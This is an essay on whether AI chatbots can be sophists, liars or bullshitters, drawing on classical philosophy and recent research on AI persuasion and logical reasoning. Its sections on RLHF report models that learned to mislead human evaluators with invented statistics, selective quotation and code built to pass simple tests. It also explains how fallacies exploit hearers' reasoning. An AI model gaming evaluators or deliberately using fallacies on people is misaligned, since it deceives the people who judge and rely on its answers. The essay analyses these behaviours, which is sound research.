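Researchers who measure persuasion usually use the thin sense. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) treats persuasion as communication that shapes, reinforces or changes people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, so even a leaflet can persuade in this sense. In the thick sense, a speaker must also intend to change the hearer's mind and have some idea of how her words might do it. She doesn't have to believe the claim herself, since competitive debaters argue for whichever side they are given.

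A liar says something she believes to be false, usually intending the hearer to believe it. If Ann thinks the shop is open and tells Bob it is shut so that he will stay at home, she has lied, even if the shop is actually shut or Bob doesn't believe her.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit, which he made a technical term. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt's example is an orator who praises his country's glorious history on a national holiday because he wants the crowd to think he is a patriot. On Frankfurt's account, the orator does hide one thing from the crowd, his indifference to whether the history is accurate.

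The table compares these acts with sophistry, as Clark and Bringsjord define it in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*.

| Act | Must it succeed? | Belief about what is said | Belief about the hearer | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin persuasion | yes | none | none | none |
| Thick persuasion | yes | none in particular | that these words might move her | that she believe or do something |
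| Lying | no | that it is false | none in particular | usually, that she believe it |
| Bullshit | no | none, since its truth doesn't matter to the speaker | none in particular | to make an impression and hide the indifference |
| Sophistry | no | that the argument is bad, or may well be | what she believes now and what she would accept | that she accept the conclusion |

Researchers can study attempts to persuade without anyone being persuaded. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* presents a test called APE, which measures how willing a model is to try to persuade a simulated person. Using a simulated person avoids exposing real people to harmful arguments. But the test examines only the model's text, so it does not establish whether an attempt involves an intention.

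### What makes someone a sophist

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has talked patients into treatments their doctors couldn't persuade them to accept. Socrates gets him to agree that oratory produces conviction without knowledge, and that it works best on audiences who don't know the subject. Plato's *Sophist* ends by defining the sophist as someone who imitates the wise while suspecting that he doesn't know what he claims to know. So the sophist, as Plato defines him, has a belief, or at least a suspicion, about his own ignorance.

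Aristotle also says that the sophist profits from apparent wisdom, but most of his *On Sophistical Refutations* is about the arguments. In one, a questioner asks whether you know the man approaching with his face covered, and you say no. He then asks whether you know Coriscus, and you say yes. The man is Coriscus, so you seem both to know and not to know the same person. The argument swaps one name for another in a sentence about what you know, which is the same mistake as in the Lois Lane case. It is just as bad an argument if an honest person offers it by mistake. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that a sophist differs from other skilled arguers in purpose rather than ability.

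Clark and Bringsjord defend the traditional view that the ancient sophists sought to persuade whether or not their conclusions were true. In their view, even the classicist Michael Gagarin concedes enough to support it, although he argues that persuasion was only one of the sophists' aims and not the most important. The core of their own definition has two parts:

1. A speaker s offers an argument α to an audience h, hoping that h will believe its conclusion, C.
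2. s knows that α is invalid or has a false premise, or at least that this "could quite possibly be" so.

They add that s will normally believe that h doesn't yet accept C but probably will after hearing α. The conclusion may be true, because a sophist can use a fallacy to convince people of a truth.

This definition replaces Plato's pretence of wisdom with specific beliefs about an argument and an audience, which makes it easier to apply to a machine. But its second part is too broad, because it also covers an economist who honestly argues for a tax cut while knowing that one of her premises may well be false. Aristotle's point about purpose helps distinguish her from a sophist. She would withdraw the argument if someone showed her that a premise was false, whereas a sophist would keep using it as long as it worked.

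The definition also fits deductive arguments best. When Costello and colleagues restricted GPT-4o to accurate claims, it still increased people's belief in conspiracies by selecting and arranging facts. Such an argument is deductively invalid, but so is a good argument from evidence. To call it sophistry, we would have to show that the evidence as a whole counts against its conclusion and that the speaker knew what it had left out.

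### A fallacy worked through

One of the specimens in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* is an argument for the death penalty:

1. If milder punishments deter crime, then we should not use capital punishment.
2. Milder punishments do not deter crime.
3. Therefore, we should use capital punishment.

Let M mean that milder punishments deter crime, and U that we should use capital punishment. The premises are M → ¬U and ¬M, and the conclusion is U. The conclusion doesn't follow, though the argument looks like a simple step from a conditional. The first premise supports a conclusion about U only if M is true, and the second premise is that M is false. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent. Suppose that no punishment deters crime, including execution, and that courts sometimes convict innocent people. Both premises could then be true and the conclusion false.

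The argument persuades people who take "if" to mean "only if", and so assume that only the success of milder punishments could count against capital punishment. In symbols, they add the premise ¬M → U. Someone who already favours capital punishment has little reason to question this premise or even notice that she has added it.

To choose this argument on purpose, a speaker s needs roughly the following states, in the notation of the cognitive calculus:

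- I(s, t, B(h, t′, U)): s intends the hearer, h, to come to believe U.
- B(s, t, ¬valid(α)): s believes that the argument is invalid.
- B(s, t, B(h, t, M → ¬U)) and B(s, t, B(h, t, ¬M)): s believes that h accepts both premises.
- B(s, t, B(h, t′, ¬M → U)): s believes that h will supply the missing premise herself.

A poor reasoner who sincerely supports capital punishment could use the same words. She might have the first and third states. But she would think the argument was valid, and she wouldn't be relying on h to overlook anything. So we can't identify a sophist from the transcript of one argument.

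Clark and Bringsjord discuss an objection that also applies here. If h already believes ¬M → U, her reasoning is valid, because U follows from ¬M → U and ¬M. They reply, about a similar case, that such a hearer goes beyond what she and the speaker have agreed on. The reply is fair, and it also explains how the trick works, since the speaker benefits from a premise without having to defend it.

Another of their specimens deceives nearly everyone. Suppose that exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

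- If there is a king in the hand, then there is an ace.
- If there isn't a king in the hand, then there is an ace.

Most people conclude that there is an ace, but there can't be. One of the statements is false, and a conditional of this kind is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Both statements have the same "then" part, so there is no ace.

Clark's lying machine uses illusions of this kind. It uses a psychological theory of human reasoning to search for an argument that leads to its chosen conclusion and that people should find easy to follow. Clark tested its arguments on two sets of problems, one where the theory predicted that people would reason correctly and one where it predicted that they would make a mistake. People who worked alone were 22 percentage points less accurate on the second set. For people who read the machine's arguments, the gap was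 68 points. In a second experiment, the gap was still 55 points when a valid argument for the right answer appeared beside the machine's fallacy.

### Are chatbots sophists or bullshitters?

Clark and Bringsjord accept that chatbots produce convincing sophisms, but conclude that these systems are instruments of sophistry rather than sophists because they lack the necessary beliefs and intentions. They call chatbots bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense and predict that future systems will combine a language model's fluency with the lying machine's explicit model of its audience.

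Literally calling chatbots bullshitters, in Frankfurt's sense, means attributing at least one intention to them, which contradicts the view that they have none. The orator in Frankfurt's example intends to impress the crowd and hide his indifference to the truth. A chatbot without intentions would, like a leaflet, share only his lack of concern for the truth.

Their demand for formal representation is also somewhat flexible. They say that a program must represent a belief report as a formula "or as an equivalent thereof", and different versions of the lying machine have stored beliefs in different ways. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as equivalent. The tags that let a model work out what Carla believes is in the cup serve some of the same functions as a formula, though nobody has shown that models can use them to pick a fallacy that will fool a particular person.

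### How persuasive models are

The best current evidence on thin persuasion is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI system that argued for it, then rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of a chat about a neutral topic. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

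| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

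In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When held to human speed and length, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. These limits also cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated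 (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

A system that wins by producing more claims doesn't need to understand its audience better than a champion debater does. But volume explains only why the AI did better than the debaters. At 55 words a message, it still matched people who had trained for years, and we can't tell from the experiment how. It might have tailored its arguments to each person, or used points that work on most people.

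In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people were significantly more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but language models were not. Truth may help a persuader because false positions are harder to defend consistently, but the paper suggests that this advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive.

### Arguing well without judging arguments well

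A sophist must be able to tell good arguments from bad ones. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2026) studied informal debates between people and language models, then tested how well the models understood those debates. The models argued coherently and changed the minds of opponents and audiences. But they could not show that they understood the debates' deeper structure, such as how good an argument was or whether a claim had supporting premises.

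De Wynter and Yuan use this result to question whether an agent has to show that it knows what it is talking about to keep up a convincing dialogue. The result is also evidence against intentional sophistry in these models, because a speaker must be able to tell whether a premise supports a conclusion to deliberately choose an argument that lacks that support.

However, a model could have an ability that it can't demonstrate when asked about it directly. Many people argue well but would do badly if asked to mark the premises in a transcript. The paper also dates from July 2025, when its first version appeared, so its results may not hold for the latest models.

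People were more critical of the arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. This may not protect them much, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make the messages less persuasive.

### Sophistry that nobody intended

A model could also learn to use bad arguments without anyone asking it to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is post-training on human approval, can reward answers for sounding right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls the result "unintended sophistry", meaning that the developers did not intend it.

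Researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved the models' work more often after training, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted as right rose from 41% to 65% with one scoring method used in training, and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

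The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. The question-answering model quoted selectively from the passage, invented statistics and defended one answer throughout, whereas the original model had sometimes switched answers partway through. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

This experiment was once among the strongest evidence that ordinary training produces sophistry, but later work has weakened it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the training had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the time they didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The separate model that scored the answers was never given the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When they reran the experiment,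 the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher scores by giving worse answers. But they had changed several things at once. When they kept the newer model and shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but the original pattern did not return, so we can't attribute that pattern to the missing text alone. They also didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they made only small checks on the programming task. They still accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

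A model that always answers B and then invents a quotation to support it is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to a sophist. It usually had no way to find out the right answer, so it couldn't have chosen its argument to defend an answer it knew was wrong. Frankfurt thought bullshit is inevitable when people have to talk about things they know nothing about, and this training put the model in that position.

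Wen and colleagues also tried a probe on the programming model. The same kind of probe had been almost perfect at detecting faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but on this model it was not much better than guessing. We would expect this result if the model had no internal record that its code was faulty. But Ying and colleagues found that truth probes trained on one kind of dishonesty often miss another, so the model might have had such a record and the probe missed it.

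### Telling a sophist from a poor reasoner

A more direct approach is to look for the state that separates a sophist from a poor reasoner, the judgement that an argument is invalid. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, did this with 1,280 syllogisms and ten open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. An argument is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are, and they counted a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the real world. These two properties can come apart:

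- Valid but implausible: all canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats.
- Invalid but plausible: no dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines.

When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy depended heavily on the conclusion:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
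| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

Plausibility raised accuracy by 39 points on valid arguments (100 − 61) and lowered it by 30 on invalid ones (98 − 68). The average, about 35 points, measures how much plausibility biases the model's judgments of validity.

To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated a validity direction from the arguments the model called valid or invalid, and a plausibility direction from the statements it called true or false. They calculated each direction by subtracting one group's average from the other's. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Between the validity and plausibility directions it was 0.48 to 0.64, an angle of about 50 to 60 degrees. The directions for two unrelated judgements, such as whether a request was harmless, were much less similar to the validity direction, so the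 overlap is unlikely to be just a general tendency to answer "yes".

They then tested whether the overlap affects the model's judgements. While the model judged whether an argument was valid, they added the plausibility direction to its activations if it had been going to say "invalid", and subtracted it if it had been going to say "valid". At some of the later layers, this reversed most of the model's judgements. Steering with the validity direction also changed the model's true-or-false judgements. Across models and prompts, the more similar the two directions were, the more the model confused validity with plausibility.

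A sophist must judge an argument invalid while expecting someone else to find it convincing. If a model's own judgement of validity shifts with the plausibility of the conclusion, a fallacy with a believable conclusion will often seem valid to the model too. When it offers such an argument, it is reasoning poorly, like the sincere supporter of capital punishment.

The confusion is partial, however. Two directions 50 degrees apart are still distinct, and the model classified most of the arguments correctly. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the effect fell from about 35 points to 10 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 points to 1 in Qwen3-14B, though the directions stayed about as similar as before. A model that reasons before it replies may therefore be able to recognise a fallacy and use it anyway. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test any frontier models, and their models judged arguments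 that someone else had written, so we don't know what happens when a model writes its own.

One could test whether a model is a sophist or a poor reasoner by asking it to argue for capital punishment to two readers, a logician and someone who often misreads "if" as "only if". A poor reasoner would use the same fallacy on both, while a sophist would use it only on the second reader. The sophist's internal state that tracks validity should also mark the argument as invalid while it is writing.

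### Does persuasion prove belief?

A system's ability to out-persuade world champion debaters doesn't show that it believes what it says. The champions can be persuasive without believing their side of the motion, and a leaflet can persuade a reader even though it has no beliefs.

A better version of the argument is that a model, unlike a leaflet, can answer objections. To answer a new one, it has to use what the hearer has just said, and interpretationists may explain this by attributing to it beliefs about her. That inference is reasonable if the model's replies depend on what she thinks, but it supports only beliefs about her and about which arguments might work on her, not a belief that the policy is good.

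There is some evidence that a model's own view affects how persuasive it is. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions, then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured, although their arguments for the other side were rated higher for quality. The difference in persuasiveness could be a sign of conviction, or the training text could contain more persuasive material for one side, which would affect both the model's stated opinion and its success in debate.

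Persuasion in the thin sense can be real even if the persuader has no beliefs, because the change happens in the hearer. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but it was still detectable. If people had only been polite to the researchers, we wouldn't expect any of the effect to last that long. The effect on donations was also real, since participants gave away real money, but it was temporary and had disappeared after about four and a half months.

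In the thick sense, the claim is partly right. A model with no beliefs or intentions could not persuade anyone on purpose, even if it changed their minds. Someone else might still be persuading people through the model, as a writer persuades readers through a leaflet. The researchers wanted participants to agree with the policies, and they told the AI to rely on information. But they didn't write its arguments and could not have known in advance what it would say to each person.

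This gap between the goal and the argument matters more for sophistry. Suppose a campaign tells a chatbot to defend capital punishment, and the chatbot uses the fallacy about milder punishments. The campaign never sees the argument, and the chatbot has no state that marks it as invalid. The argument is sophistical in Aristotle's sense, because it seems good but isn't, and it may well convince the voter who reads it. But nobody chose it because it was flawed, so nobody involved is a sophist.
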